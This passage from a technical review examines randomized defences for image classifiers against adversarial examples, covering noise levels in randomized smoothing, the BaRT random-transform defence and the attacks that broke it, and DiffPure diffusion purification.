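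*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) shows that the allowance becomes very large as the number of pixels grows, because the length of a noise vector at a given noise level is almost constant in high dimensions. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 channel values. At $\sigma = 0.500$, its noise has an L2 norm of about 194.0, with a standard deviation of about 0.35. At $\sigma = 0.505$, the norm is about 195.9. A classifier could therefore in principle distinguish two noise levels that differ by only 1% almost every time, and a proof that assumes nothing about the classifier must cover one that gives different answers at the two levels. So $\sigma(x)$ can hardly change between nearby images, which removes most of the benefit of letting it vary.

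On CIFAR-10, with 3,072 channel values, the same 1% change moves the norm by less than its normal variation, so there is more room to adapt. This fits the paper's finding that its own method, which comes with a proof, works well on small and medium-sized problems. The method eases the cap on large certificates and, on simpler datasets, the conflict between accuracy and robustness. The paper nevertheless finds limited potential for improvement over a constant noise level, and it criticises some earlier methods for varying the level without mathematical justification. Certificates from such methods may be false, which is worse than a small certificate from a poorly chosen constant.

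### A model in which training removes the protection

A certificate covers only small perturbations. Gao and colleagues studied whether noise still protects a network against larger ones once the network copes well with noise. Their model has a single input number $x$ and two equally common classes, $y = -1$ and $y = +1$, where $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean $y$ and variance 1. Without a defence, the best classifier outputs the sign of $x$. The attacker may move $x$ by up to $\epsilon$ in either direction.

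The defence adds a random number $\theta$ with mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$. The model then compares three stages:

1. The classifier is still the sign of its input, so it answers with the sign of $x + \theta$. It makes many errors, because the noise has pushed the inputs upwards by 1 on average.
2. Training on noisy inputs moves the threshold from 0 to 1, so the classifier answers with the sign of $x + \theta - 1$.
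3. The defence takes a majority vote over many draws of $\theta$. The noise averages out, and the answer becomes the sign of $x$, as if there were no defence.

Let $\Phi$ be the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, and let $\Phi'(z) = \Phi(z/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2})$. The chance that the classifier is right after the attack, as a fraction of the chance that it was right before, is

$$\frac{\Phi'(-\epsilon)+\Phi'(2-\epsilon)}{\Phi'(0)+\Phi'(2)}, \qquad \frac{\Phi'(1-\epsilon)}{\Phi'(1)}, \qquad \frac{\Phi(1-\epsilon)}{\Phi(1)}$$

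before training, after training and after voting. With a noise variance of 1 and a budget of 0.5, the trained classifier has a clean accuracy of $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2}) = 0.760$ and an accuracy under attack of $\Phi(0.5/\sqrt{2}) = 0.638$, which gives a ratio of 0.839. The full results are:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robustness among inputs first classified correctly | Adversarial accuracy over all inputs |
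|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, no training | 0.711 | 0.857 | 0.609 |
| Noise and training | 0.760 | 0.839 | 0.638 |
| Noise, training and voting | 0.841 | 0.822 | 0.691 |
| No defence | 0.841 | 0.822 | 0.691 |

When robustness is measured only on inputs that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, each reduction in noise that makes the classifier more accurate also makes it less robust. The ranking of noise levels reverses when all inputs are counted, and using no noise is then best. The defended classifier scores higher on the first measure because it misclassifies borderline inputs before the attack, which excludes them from the count.

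Raising the noise level widens the gap between the robustness score, which is measured only on inputs first classified correctly, and adversarial accuracy, which is measured on all inputs. After training, a noise variance of 3 gives a robustness score of 0.866 but an adversarial accuracy of only 0.599. In this model, for any budget below 1, the adversarial accuracy of a trained classifier without voting falls as the noise increases.

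Gao and colleagues formalise this pattern in a theorem. They define invariance as the probability that the defended classifier gives the same answer as the undefended one. As training moves the threshold towards 1 and voting is then applied, invariance and clean accuracy strictly increase, while robustness among inputs first classified correctly strictly decreases. Perfect voting removes all the protection that the noise provided.

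### How far the theorem reaches

The proof assumes that the defence only adds $\theta$ to the input, that training can only move the threshold, and that voting comes after training and uses enough draws to remove the randomness. It also sets the noise variance and the attacker's budget both to 1 to simplify the algebra.

The last assumption affects what the theorem means. With a budget of 1, adversarial accuracy over all inputs is exactly 50% at every threshold, with or without voting. The robustness score is then 50% divided by clean accuracy, so it must fall as clean accuracy rises. Gao and colleagues report clean accuracies of 71.1%, 76.0% and 84.1% for the three stages and robustness scores of 70.4%, 65.8% and 59.4%, and each pair multiplies to 50%. The attacker does equally well against all three classifiers, which differ only in how many inputs they classify correctly before the attack.

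The calculation also uses the same draw of $\theta$ before and after the attack, whereas a deployed defence makes a new draw each time. With fresh draws, a variance of 1 and a budget of 0.5, the robustness score among inputs first classified correctly becomes about 0.753 without training, 0.722 with training and 0.822 with voting. Training still lowers the score, but voting now gives the highest score of the three.

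A classifier with one threshold is also a special case. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* proves that smoothing a linear two-class classifier with Gaussian noise does not change it, so voting was bound to cancel the defence in this model. Smoothing can, however, change the curved and irregular decision boundaries of neural networks. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the smoothed networks were considerably more robust than an undefended network of the same design, even though each prediction was a vote over 100,000 noisy copies of the input.

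Training also does much less in the model than in practice. It only corrects for the noise having a mean of 1. With ordinary noise centred on zero, the threshold would already be right and no training would be needed. A real network, by contrast, has to learn to recognise images that look very different from its usual training data. The theorem therefore gives a clear example of a conflict between invariance and robustness, but experiments are needed to show whether real networks behave the same way.

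### Noise levels under attack

Gao and colleagues ran such an experiment on Imagenette, with a network that classified 96.9% of clean images correctly. They varied $\sigma$ from 0.10 to 0.50 in steps of 0.05. At each level, they attacked the network before and after fine-tuning it for 30 epochs (passes through the training data) on images with that much noise. The attack ran 200 steps of a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, did not use EOT, and could change each channel value by up to 8/255.

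At noise levels of 0.3 or more, attacks aiming for one particular wrong label almost never succeeded before fine-tuning, but succeeded much more often after it. Fine-tuning also helped attacks that accepted any wrong label, though less clearly. Fine-tuning under a random combination of image transformations had a similar effect.

However, a failed attack on the network without fine-tuning is weak evidence of protection. A network that has never been trained on heavy noise may give nearly the same wrong answer to every noisy image, which makes it hard to push towards the attacker's chosen label. For attacks that accept any wrong label, the success rate covers only images that were classified correctly before the attack. As in the first row of the table above, the network without fine-tuning therefore has a high robustness score and many errors that the score excludes.

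The attack may also have been weaker against some networks than others. Gradients are probably less useful to an attacker when the network can't classify noisy images, so fine-tuning could have helped the attacker find adversarial examples that already existed. Gao and colleagues argue that the strength of the attack doesn't matter because they compare two networks under the same attack. This comparison shows that fine-tuning makes this attack more effective, but not how much of the change is a real loss of robustness.

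Their tests on ImageNet show how much harder the attack becomes at higher noise. They used two networks from the smoothing experiments, one trained and tested at $\sigma = 0.25$ (67% clean accuracy) and the other at $\sigma = 0.50$ (57%). Every attack aimed for a particular wrong label. They tried 10 to 1,000 steps, 1 to 20 draws per step and four step sizes. At $\sigma = 0.25$, plain PGD did well if it ran for enough steps. At $\sigma = 0.50$, averaging over several draws clearly helped. An attack with 100 steps of 10 draws succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps of one draw, though both used 1,000 gradient computations.

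The defence may protect fewer than 59.7% of images, even though the attack's success rate was 40.3%. An attacker who accepts any wrong label has an easier task, and one with more computation might do better at either task. If plain PGD had already reached its best result at 0.25, a sweep that used it at every noise level would have overstated the protection at 0.50, relative to 0.25, by at least 5.5 percentage points.

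The certificates don't cover these attacks. Changing every channel value of a 224-by-224 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 12.2, while the largest L2 radius the defence could certify at $\sigma = 0.50$ was 1.91. The certified accuracies therefore don't help an operator who expects such changes to choose $\sigma$.

### Noise layers and noise unseen in training

Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared noise with other ways of degrading an image, including several kinds of compression. Against an attacker who didn't know about the defence, all of them worked about equally well when they changed the image by the same L2 distance. At the best distance, accuracy recovered from 0% to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. The size of the change therefore mattered more than whether it was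 random or the shape of the noise.

Keeping the noise level secret doesn't help much. On CIFAR-10, a network defended with Gaussian noise had 51.5% accuracy against an attacker who prepared for Gaussian noise, but only 23.8% against one who prepared for strong Laplace noise, which produces large values more often. Both attackers took only one step that accounted for the defence, and with unlimited steps accuracy fell to 0%. An attacker who doesn't know $\sigma$ can apparently prepare for more noise than the defence uses.

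Dziedzic and Krishnan had better results from adding noise both to the image and inside the network. The defence they tested, RobustNet, adds noise to the input of every convolutional layer (a layer that detects patterns in small areas of the image). On CIFAR-10, the noise level was 0.2 before the first layer and 0.1 before each of the others. Against attacks that took the defence into account, this combination worked better than noise of 0.2 or 0.3 on the image alone, or 0.1 in the inner layers alone. Testing different levels of image noise alone would therefore have missed the best setting they found.

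The noise levels needed manual tuning. Dziedzic and Krishnan used the standard deviation of the values entering each layer as a guide, and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, they chose 0.08 for the first layer and 0.07 for the rest. When they learned the levels during training instead, the noise was usually too weak and the network much less robust, because training minimises error on the training examples and reducing the noise usually lowers that error.

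RobustNet's results are probably too favourable. Adding EOT to the attack, with 10 draws per step, lowered accuracy by about 10% compared with plain PGD, and further draws had progressively smaller effects. Dziedzic and Krishnan conclude that the defence makes gradients random and that EOT only partly overcomes this. A stronger attack might narrow the differences between noise levels or change how they rank.

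They also added noise to the network's weights, where training with noise had an especially clear effect. In a network trained without noise, a level of 0.01 barely affected clean accuracy and gave no protection, while 0.02 reduced the network to random guessing. They found no useful setting in between. Training with the noise restored clean accuracy, and a network trained at 0.07 was more robust than the original, though less accurate on clean images. They estimate that a network needs to be trained with noise once the noise is about as large as the normal variation in the values it is added to.

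Dziedzic and Krishnan conclude that noise gives almost no protection against informed attackers unless the network has trained with it. This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, who found that such training weakens the defence. Much of the disagreement comes from their different measures. Dziedzic and Krishnan measure accuracy over all test images, so a network that can't recognise noisy images scores badly even before an attack. Gao and colleagues measure how often attacks succeed, which leaves out most of those errors. The one-dimensional model reproduces both results: training raises adversarial accuracy over all inputs from 0.609 to 0.638 but lowers the robustness score from 0.857 to 0.839.

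### A mismatched level and a badly chosen one

The noise level used at prediction can fail because it differs from the training level, or because it matches that level but doesn't suit the task. In the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tables above, the two levels are always equal, so those results show only how well each matched level suits the task.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* also tests mismatches between training and prediction noise, fixing the prediction noise at 0.50 and varying the training noise. Certified accuracy was lower whenever the two differed, and training with too little noise seemed to reduce it more than training with too much. An operator who is unsure how much noise the deployed system will use should therefore probably train with noise at the upper end of the likely range. The test covers only one prediction noise level, so the loss of accuracy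 could be larger or smaller at others.

Comparing the system with a network trained at the new prediction noise level separates the loss caused by heavier noise from the loss caused by the mismatch between training and prediction noise. For example, the ImageNet network trained at 0.25 is 67% accurate at that level. If an operator raises the prediction noise to 0.50, accuracy might fall to 40% (an invented figure). A network trained at 0.50 gets 57% at that level, so 10 of the 27 points lost come from the heavier noise and 17 from the mismatch. Retraining at 0.50 would recover the 17 points, but recovering the other 10 would require less noise or a better network.

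Before fine-tuning, the Imagenette experiment measures the combined effect of noise level and mismatch, because the training noise stays at zero while the prediction noise rises to 0.50. After fine-tuning, the training and prediction noise levels match, so the second curve shows only the effect of the level as $\sigma$ increases. The gap between the two curves at the same $\sigma$ shows the effect of mismatch.

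A mismatch in noise level between certification and prediction is more dangerous than one between training and prediction, which only makes certificates smaller. If an operator certifies images at $\sigma = 0.50$ and then lowers the prediction noise to 0.25 to improve accuracy, the old certificates no longer apply and the operator has to compute them again.

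## Combined random image transformations

In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) introduced BaRT, which chains many different image transformations together at random. They hoped that individually weak defences would add up to a strong one. BaRT has dozens of parameters, whereas a Gaussian noise defence has one main parameter and changes every image in the same way. BaRT's designers set the transformation strengths by eye. Other researchers later searched for better values, and their best version kept 71% accuracy under a standard attack but only 6% under a stronger one.

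### How BaRT builds a chain

BaRT has 25 transformations in ten groups. Some groups, such as denoising, have several members, while JPEG compression and swirling the image stand alone. For each prediction, the defence does the following:

1. It picks $k$ of the ten groups without repeats and puts them in random order.
2. It picks one transformation from each of those groups.
3. It draws the strength of each transformation from a fixed range and applies them one after another.

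The JPEG quality, for example, is between 55 and 95, and cropping removes 10 to 50 pixels from each edge of a 224-pixel-wide image. The designers adjusted these ranges on ten training images so that they could still reliably tell what each image showed. They left more careful tuning to future research. Their method keeps images recognisable to people but doesn't measure how hard the images are to attack.

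The parameter they studied most was $k$, the length of the chain. Raising $k$ from 5 to 10 reduces the number of ways to choose the groups from 252 to one, because the defence then uses all ten groups every time. However, the groups can be applied in more orders, so the number of ordered chains rises from 30,240 to about 3.6 million. The image also goes through twice as many transformations.

### The original results

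NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* gives the main ImageNet results. Top-5 accuracy is the percentage of images for which the correct category is among the network's five highest-ranked predictions, and top-1 accuracy uses only the highest-ranked prediction.

| Network | Clean, top-1 | Clean, top-5 | Attacked, top-1 | Attacked, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
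| ResNet-50, no defence | 76% | 93% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Inception V3, adversarially trained | 78% | 94% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, $k=5$ | 65% | 85% | 16% | 51% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, $k=10$ | 65% | 85% | 36% | 57% |

Raff and colleagues claim up to a 24-fold improvement over previous work, which matches the ratio of 36% to 1.5%. The ratio is large mainly because the comparison network did so badly. Clean accuracy is 65% with both five and ten transformations, which suggests that adding the second five does not reduce it. In targeted attacks, where the attacker wants one particular wrong label, the success rate fell to 0% with ten transformations.

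The designers had two other reasons to think the protection was real. With five transformations, increasing the attack from 40 to 520 steps lowered top-1 accuracy only from 19.4% to 18.3%. They also measured the absolute cosine similarity between the attacker's gradients at successive steps, which is 1 for gradients along the same line and 0 for gradients at right angles. It averaged 0.37 with one transformation, 0.07 with five and 0.016 with ten. They concluded that the attack failed because no single perturbation could work against so many combinations.

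But these measurements don't show that the gradients were useless to the attacker, because very noisy estimates of a useful direction would also be almost at right angles to each other. An ImageNet image of this size has 150,528 channel values, and two random directions in that many dimensions have an average absolute similarity of about 0.002, an eighth of the measured 0.016. If the similarity comes from a direction that all the gradients share, the average of 100 such gradients would have a similarity of about 0.8 to that direction. This calculation is rough, because real gradients are larger in some parts of an image than in others and the absolute value also counts gradients that point in opposite directions.

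NVIDIA also argues that attacks on BaRT take too much computing time to be practical, because running all of its own took almost a year of computing time on its DGX machines. That total covers a whole research project, whereas an attacker may need to alter only one image. An attack with 1,000 steps and ten draws per step needs 10,000 transformed copies of the image. At 0.3 seconds each, consistent with the "few hundred milliseconds" that NVIDIA reports, transforming them would take about 50 minutes. Computing the gradients would add to this, but the attack would still be feasible.

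The number of draws per prediction also affects accuracy. When the designers averaged 13 chains of five transformations each, clean accuracy returned to the level of the undefended network. Top-5 accuracy under attack rose from 55.4% to 71.4%, but top-1 accuracy did not improve. When the total number of transformations was fixed, one long chain gave the best top-1 accuracy under attack, while several short chains gave better clean accuracy and better top-5 accuracy under attack. The best chain length therefore depends on how many chains the defence averages and which score the operator cares about, at least under the attack the designers used.

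### Misleading gradients

That attack had a weakness. Some BaRT transformations have no usable gradient, so the designers used BPDA, training a small neural network to imitate each transformation and taking the gradient from the imitation. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT, because its designers could not release their code, and tested whether the imitations were good enough. On Imagenette, with ten transformations per chain and a budget of 16/255, they ran 40-step EOT attacks that differed only in how they computed gradients:

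| Pool of transformations | Clean accuracy | Imitation networks | Ignoring the transformations | Exact gradients where available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly complete (26 types) | 88.1% | 52.3% | 36.5% | 25.2% |
| Differentiable only (21 types) | 87.4% | 65.3% | 41.3% | 26.1% |

The last three columns give adversarial accuracy, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. Attacks that used the imitation networks were weaker than attacks that treated every transformation as if it did nothing. One reason is that each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, while cropping and enlarging an image can move a pixel much further. The imitation networks were also trained on unaltered images, but during an attack most of them receive images that other transformations have already changed. One inaccurate imitation in a chain of ten can spoil the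 whole gradient.

The weak attack also distorted the comparison between the two pools. With imitation networks, the differentiable pool looked 13 points more robust than the nearly complete one, but with exact gradients the difference was less than a point. The imitation networks' inaccurate gradients probably also explain why 520 steps did little more than 40 against the original BaRT, since extra steps don't help much if the gradient points the wrong way.

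Sitawarin and colleagues recommend that defences of this kind use only differentiable transformations, so that researchers can test them properly. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, and ordinary rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. They replaced it with

$$\lfloor x \rceil_{\text{approx}} = \lfloor x \rceil + (x - \lfloor x \rceil)^3,$$

where $\lfloor x \rceil$ is the nearest whole number to $x$. This turns 3.4 into 3.064, close to the correct 3, but with a slope of 0.48 that an attacker can follow. The defence itself uses the smooth version too, so the attacker's gradients are exact for this defence but not for one with ordinary JPEG compression.

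### A search for better settings

BaRT might have failed because of its settings, so before designing a new attack, Sitawarin and colleagues tried to build the most robust defence of this kind they could. They started with 33 differentiable transformations in seven groups. For each place in the chain, their defence draws a transformation type without replacement and randomly sets whether to apply it and at what strength.

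Each type of transformation could have two parameters, one for the probability of applying it and one for the distribution of its strength. Bayesian optimisation works poorly with so many parameters, so the search tuned only one per type. Transformations with an adjustable strength, such as noise, were always applied, and the search tuned their strength. For the others, such as flipping the image, it tuned the probability. This left up to 33 parameters between 0 and 1, and setting any of them to zero removes the corresponding transformation.

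A search stopped early if at least 80 trials had finished and the last 40 had brought no improvement. Each trial tested only 200 images, so a score near 50% had a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the search couldn't reliably distinguish settings whose scores differed by a few points.

They ran several searches on different subsets of the transformations and used the results to start a larger search. They then removed the types that this search had set to zero and searched again. The chain length had to be a whole number, which their optimiser couldn't handle directly, so they compared different lengths by hand. The final Imagenette defence applies 14 transformations from a pool of 18.

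### From 71% to 6%

These are the accuracies of the tuned defences, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on Imagenette:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12% | 89.04% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.13% | 85.46% |
| Standard EOT | 33.83% | 70.79% |
| New attack | 29.91% | 6.34% |

Compared with standard EOT, the new attack lowered accuracy by another 64 points on Imagenette but by only four on CIFAR-10.

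Gradient variance, meaning how much the gradient changes from one random draw to the next, makes the attack harder. The attacker computes the gradient through the transformation, so it depends on which transformation was drawn. If one draw flips the image and blurs it, and another swirls it and removes half the colours, the two gradients may have opposite signs at a given pixel, so that following one would brighten the pixel and following the other would darken it. When the variance is high, the attacker needs many more draws to find the best direction, even if the defended network is just as easy to fool.

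Part of this variance comes from the random order of the transformations. When Sitawarin and colleagues used one order for all ten draws within an attack step, the variance of the gradient signs fell from 0.97 to 0.94, where 1 means that the draws disagree as much as coin flips. If all pixels behaved alike, the share of draws that agree on a pixel's direction would rise from about 59% to about 62%. Each step then reflects only one order, and the attack has to cover the others in later steps, but standard EOT cut accuracy to 51.44% instead of 70.79%. The defence still shuffled its transformations when making predictions, so about 19 points of its apparent robustness came from how the attack handled the order.

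The new attack combines this with the averaged raw scores, the extra weight on shortcut connections and the mixed momentum described earlier. At each step, it adds the sign of the latest gradient estimate $\hat{G}$ to $B$ running totals and moves the image by their average:

$$v_b \leftarrow \mu_b v_b + \mathrm{sgn}(\hat{G}), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \frac{\gamma}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} v_b.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the step size, and each $\mu_b$ determines how slowly earlier gradients decay in the corresponding total. With $\mu_b = 0.9$, a gradient from ten steps ago still has 35% of its original weight, and with $\mu_b = 0.99$ it has 90%. Plain PGD moves a pixel by the same amount at every step, even when its gradients are inconsistent. With momentum, contradictory gradients mostly cancel before the pixel moves, while consistent ones build up.

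Momentum contributed most to the attack. Without it, the other improvements reduced accuracy only to 51%. With the mixed momentum but without the new loss and the extra weight on shortcut connections, accuracy fell to 23%, though more slowly. All the improvements together reduced accuracy to 6%.

AutoAttack's mode for randomised defences did even worse than its standard version, lowering Imagenette accuracy only from 89.04% to 88.62% under average scoring. The standard version ends with an attack that uses only the model's outputs, not gradients. Under the stricter scoring rule described earlier, that attack lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 77.3%. This is weak evidence of how the defence would hold up against a persistent query-based attacker, because the attack ran last and only on images that the other attacks had failed to break. Gao and colleagues point out that an attacker who can only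 submit queries may still be able to infer the transformations and average over them on a separate model, unless the set of transformations changes over time.

### One group at a time

Sitawarin and colleagues also tested each of the seven groups separately on Imagenette. The attack used 200 steps, 20 draws per step and a different optimiser in place of the mixed momentum.

| Group | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
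|---|---|---|
| Noise injection | 80.93% | 8.35% |
| Lossy compression | 83.56% | 3.56% |
| Geometric changes | 88.42% | 0.83% |
| Colour changes | 94.40% | 0.00% |
| Blur | 97.32% | 0.00% |
| Edge detection | 97.64% | 0.00% |
| Stylisation | 98.31% | 0.00% |

The groups that reduced clean accuracy most kept the most accuracy under attack. Noise may have defended better than blur only because it was stronger, since the test didn't match the groups on clean accuracy or on how much they changed the image. Dziedzic and Krishnan's experiments, described earlier, suggest that the amount of change can matter more than the kind, at least against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

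Blur, edge detection and stylisation gave higher clean accuracy than the undefended network's 95.41%. Training on varied images or averaging several predictions may have helped. These groups are useful for improving accuracy on ordinary photographs, but on their own they gave no measurable protection against adversarial examples.

Noise injection alone kept 8.35% accuracy under attack, slightly more than the full defence's 6.34%, although the full defence faced a stronger attack. Sitawarin and colleagues expect that more attack steps would bring the remaining groups to zero as well. The test therefore can't identify the most secure group, but it shows that a defence can transform images in many ways and still not resist attack.

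Gao and colleagues got a worse result for BaRT's noise injection, which picks the type of noise at random. On ImageNet, with a budget of 8/255 and a network that had not trained on the noise, targeted attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time, using either 10 steps with 10 draws each or 100 steps with one draw each. The budget that left 8.35% on Imagenette was twice as large. The networks, datasets and noise strengths differ, so no single robustness figure describes noise injection across settings.

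### Tuning against a weak attack

The search on Imagenette may have picked a setting because it slowed the attack, not because it made the network harder to fool. This is an inference, because Sitawarin and colleagues did not run the full attack on the settings the search rejected.

According to the convergence result described earlier, the error from noisy gradients shrinks with the square root of the number of steps. This suggests that such gradients would help a setting roughly three times as much in the 100-step search as in a 1,000-step test.

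Some of the results fit this explanation. The rebuilt BaRT with only differentiable transformations had 87.4% clean accuracy and 26.1% under standard EOT. The tuned defence had similar clean accuracy (89.0%) but 70.8% under standard EOT. If tuning had made the network much harder to fool, a good part of that 45-point gain should have remained under the new attack, but accuracy fell to 6.3%. The two defences used different networks, training schedules and chain lengths, so the comparison isn't clean. We also don't know how the rebuilt BaRT would do against the new attack. If its accuracy fell to zero, tuning could have brought a real gain of about six points.

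Of the 18 transformation types that the search kept, nine come from blur, edge detection and stylisation, the three groups that gave no protection on their own despite their high clean accuracy. The search kept all four stylisation types, both edge detectors and three of the four blurs, but only three of the seven kinds of noise. The blurs and edge detectors may help when combined with other transformations. The search may also have kept them because they preserve clean accuracy while making the gradients more varied, which a search with a 100-step attack would favour.

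This explanation does not extend well to CIFAR-10. The same kind of search produced a defence against which standard EOT was almost as effective as the new attack, so noisy gradients account for little of the defence's measured robustness. CIFAR-10 images are much smaller, and some of the transformations work poorly at low resolution, so the search may have produced a different kind of defence. The budget was also half as large.

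A researcher could test the inference by running the full attack on, for example, ten of the top-scoring settings from the search and ten from the middle of the ranking. If the middle settings did as well as the top ones, the search score would be a poor guide to robustness. If the top settings still did better, the weak attack would be good enough for choosing a setting, even though it greatly overstated each setting's robustness.

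### The number of transformations

When Sitawarin and colleagues repeated their search for each chain length on CIFAR-10, longer chains were generally more robust. Gao and colleagues caution that BaRT may not become stronger with more transformations, which they consider a drawback of the defence.

These two findings are compatible because they concern different ways of lengthening the chain. A search can weaken or switch off a harmful transformation, so a longer chain need not be much worse than a shorter one. An operator who adds transformations at fixed strengths has no such safeguard, and some additions could undo the effect of others. For example, blurring an image after adding noise averages neighbouring pixels and removes part of the noise. The order of the transformations therefore matters, and a longer random chain has more opportunities for one transformation to cancel another.

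The CIFAR-10 trend is probably not just due to noisy gradients, since the final defence there lost only a few more points of accuracy under the new attack. This result is weak evidence about Imagenette, where the same change of attack lowered the tuned defence's accuracy by 64 points. The original BaRT results are no better evidence. Accuracy under attack rose from 16% to 36% between five and ten transformations, but each extra transformation also added another faulty gradient for the attack to pass through.

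### Before and after fine-tuning

A network defended by a long chain of transformations needs to be trained on the chain's output. Gao and colleagues tested how this training affects the protection, using chains of up to six BaRT transformations on Imagenette. For each chain length, they attacked the network before and after fine-tuning, with the same starting network, version of PGD and budget as in their noise experiments.

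Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy above 90%, but it also raised the success rate of both targeted and untargeted attacks to nearly 100%, making the defence almost useless. Accuracy and attack success rose together as fine-tuning went on, as the paper's theorem on invariance predicts for a much simpler classifier.

As with Gaussian noise, part of the change may come from how success is counted, because the score for untargeted attacks excludes images that the untuned network misclassified before the attack. The final result is easier to interpret because, if a network classifies more than 90% of images correctly and the attack then fools it on nearly all of those, its adversarial accuracy over all images is close to zero whichever rule we use.

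The experiment stopped at six transformations to save training time. The paper describes the original BaRT as using 25, but that is the size of the pool, from which NVIDIA reports choosing up to ten at a time. The experiment therefore covers more than half of the original range of chain lengths. It includes $k=5$, for which the original evaluation reported 16% top-1 accuracy under attack on ImageNet. ImageNet has 100 times as many categories as Imagenette, which should make a network easier to fool, so the original figure was probably far too high.

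Longer chains also need more draws per prediction. Gao and colleagues explain that one draw is enough for most defences with little randomness, but defences with as much randomness as BaRT use 500 or more. They also describe a stricter rule that rejects an image unless every draw gives the same label. They didn't use it, because it would reject too many ordinary images.

### Adding adversarial training

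Random transformations could still be useful on top of another defence. Sitawarin and colleagues combined their tuned defences with adversarial training and compared the result with two adversarially trained networks that don't transform their inputs. One was trained with the standard method of Mądry and colleagues, and the other with TRADES, a variant that balances clean accuracy against robustness.

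| Defence | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.41% | 0.00% | 95.10% | 0.00% |
| Standard adversarial training | 78.25% | 37.10% | 81.90% | 45.30% |
| TRADES | 87.43% | 33.19% | 81.26% | 46.89% |
| Random transformations | 89.04% | 6.34% | 81.12% | 29.91% |
| Random transformations and adversarial training | 88.83% | 8.68% | 80.69% | 41.30% |

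On CIFAR-10, TRADES and the random transformations have almost the same clean accuracy, but TRADES is 17 points more accurate under attack. On Imagenette, TRADES loses less than two points of clean accuracy and has five times the accuracy under attack. Even after a long search for good settings, the random defence was worse than a network with no randomness.

Adversarial training raised the random defence's accuracy under attack by 11 points on CIFAR-10 but by only two on Imagenette, again probably because the attack is slow. Adversarial training works only if the attack produces strong examples during training, and ten steps are usually enough for an ordinary network. Sitawarin and colleagues used 50, but their attack needs far more against the random defence. Training against 1,000-step attacks might give a robust network on Imagenette, but they didn't have enough compute to try it.

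The combined defence also reused the transformation settings from the earlier search, which had evaluated networks without adversarial training. Settings with less varied gradients might suit the combination better, because a 50-step attack could then find stronger adversarial examples for the network to train on. Sitawarin and colleagues did not repeat the search with adversarial training, so the combination might do better than 8.68% on Imagenette with other settings.

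## Noising and denoising with diffusion models

Random noise can hide an attacker's perturbation, but it also makes the image harder to classify. Diffusion purification tries to avoid this problem by removing the noise before classification. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known version. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that generates images by starting from noise and removing a little at a time. The diffusion model and the classifier are separate, so an operator can put DiffPure in front of an existing classifier without retraining either.

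### How DiffPure cleans an image

For each prediction, DiffPure does the following:

1. It scales the channel values to run from −1 to 1 and adds noise up to a chosen time $t^*$.
2. It runs the diffusion model backwards from $t^*$ to 0, removing some of the noise at each step.
3. It passes the result to the classifier.

The first step takes a single calculation,

$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\;x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\;z,$$

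where $z$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The number $\bar\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t^*$ rises, so the image fades while the noise grows.

In the second step, the network estimates the noise $\hat z$ in the current image and computes a slightly cleaner one:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\hat z(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z_t.$$

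Here $\beta_t$ is the variance of the noise that step $t$ of the forward process adds. The last term adds a little fresh noise, which makes the reverse process random too.

Besides $t^*$, the operator can choose the number of denoising steps, since the model can skip some to save time. The operator can also choose the sampler, which is the rule for each backward step. The DDPM sampler includes the fresh noise, while the DDIM sampler leaves it out. Some versions add guidance, which pulls the image back towards the input with an adjustable strength. The whole procedure can also be repeated, either purifying the same image several times in a row or averaging the predictions from separate runs.

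### How much noise to add

Papers write $t^*$ either as a step number or as a fraction of the total number of steps $T$, so with $T = 1000$, 100 and 0.1 mean the same thing. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) uses $T = 1000$ and a schedule in which $\beta_t$ rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. The product of $1-\beta_t$ over the first $t^*$ steps, $\bar\alpha_{t^*}$, is then 0.897 at step 100, which gives noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-0.897} = 0.32$. At step 200 the product is 0.659 and the standard deviation is 0.58.

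A perturbation of 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale doubles to 0.063 on the scale from −1 to 1, and then fades along with the image:

| $t^*$ | Image multiplied by | Noise (standard deviation) | Largest perturbation per value | Noise ÷ perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.059 | 5.4 |
| 200 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.051 | 11.5 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.040 | 19.7 |

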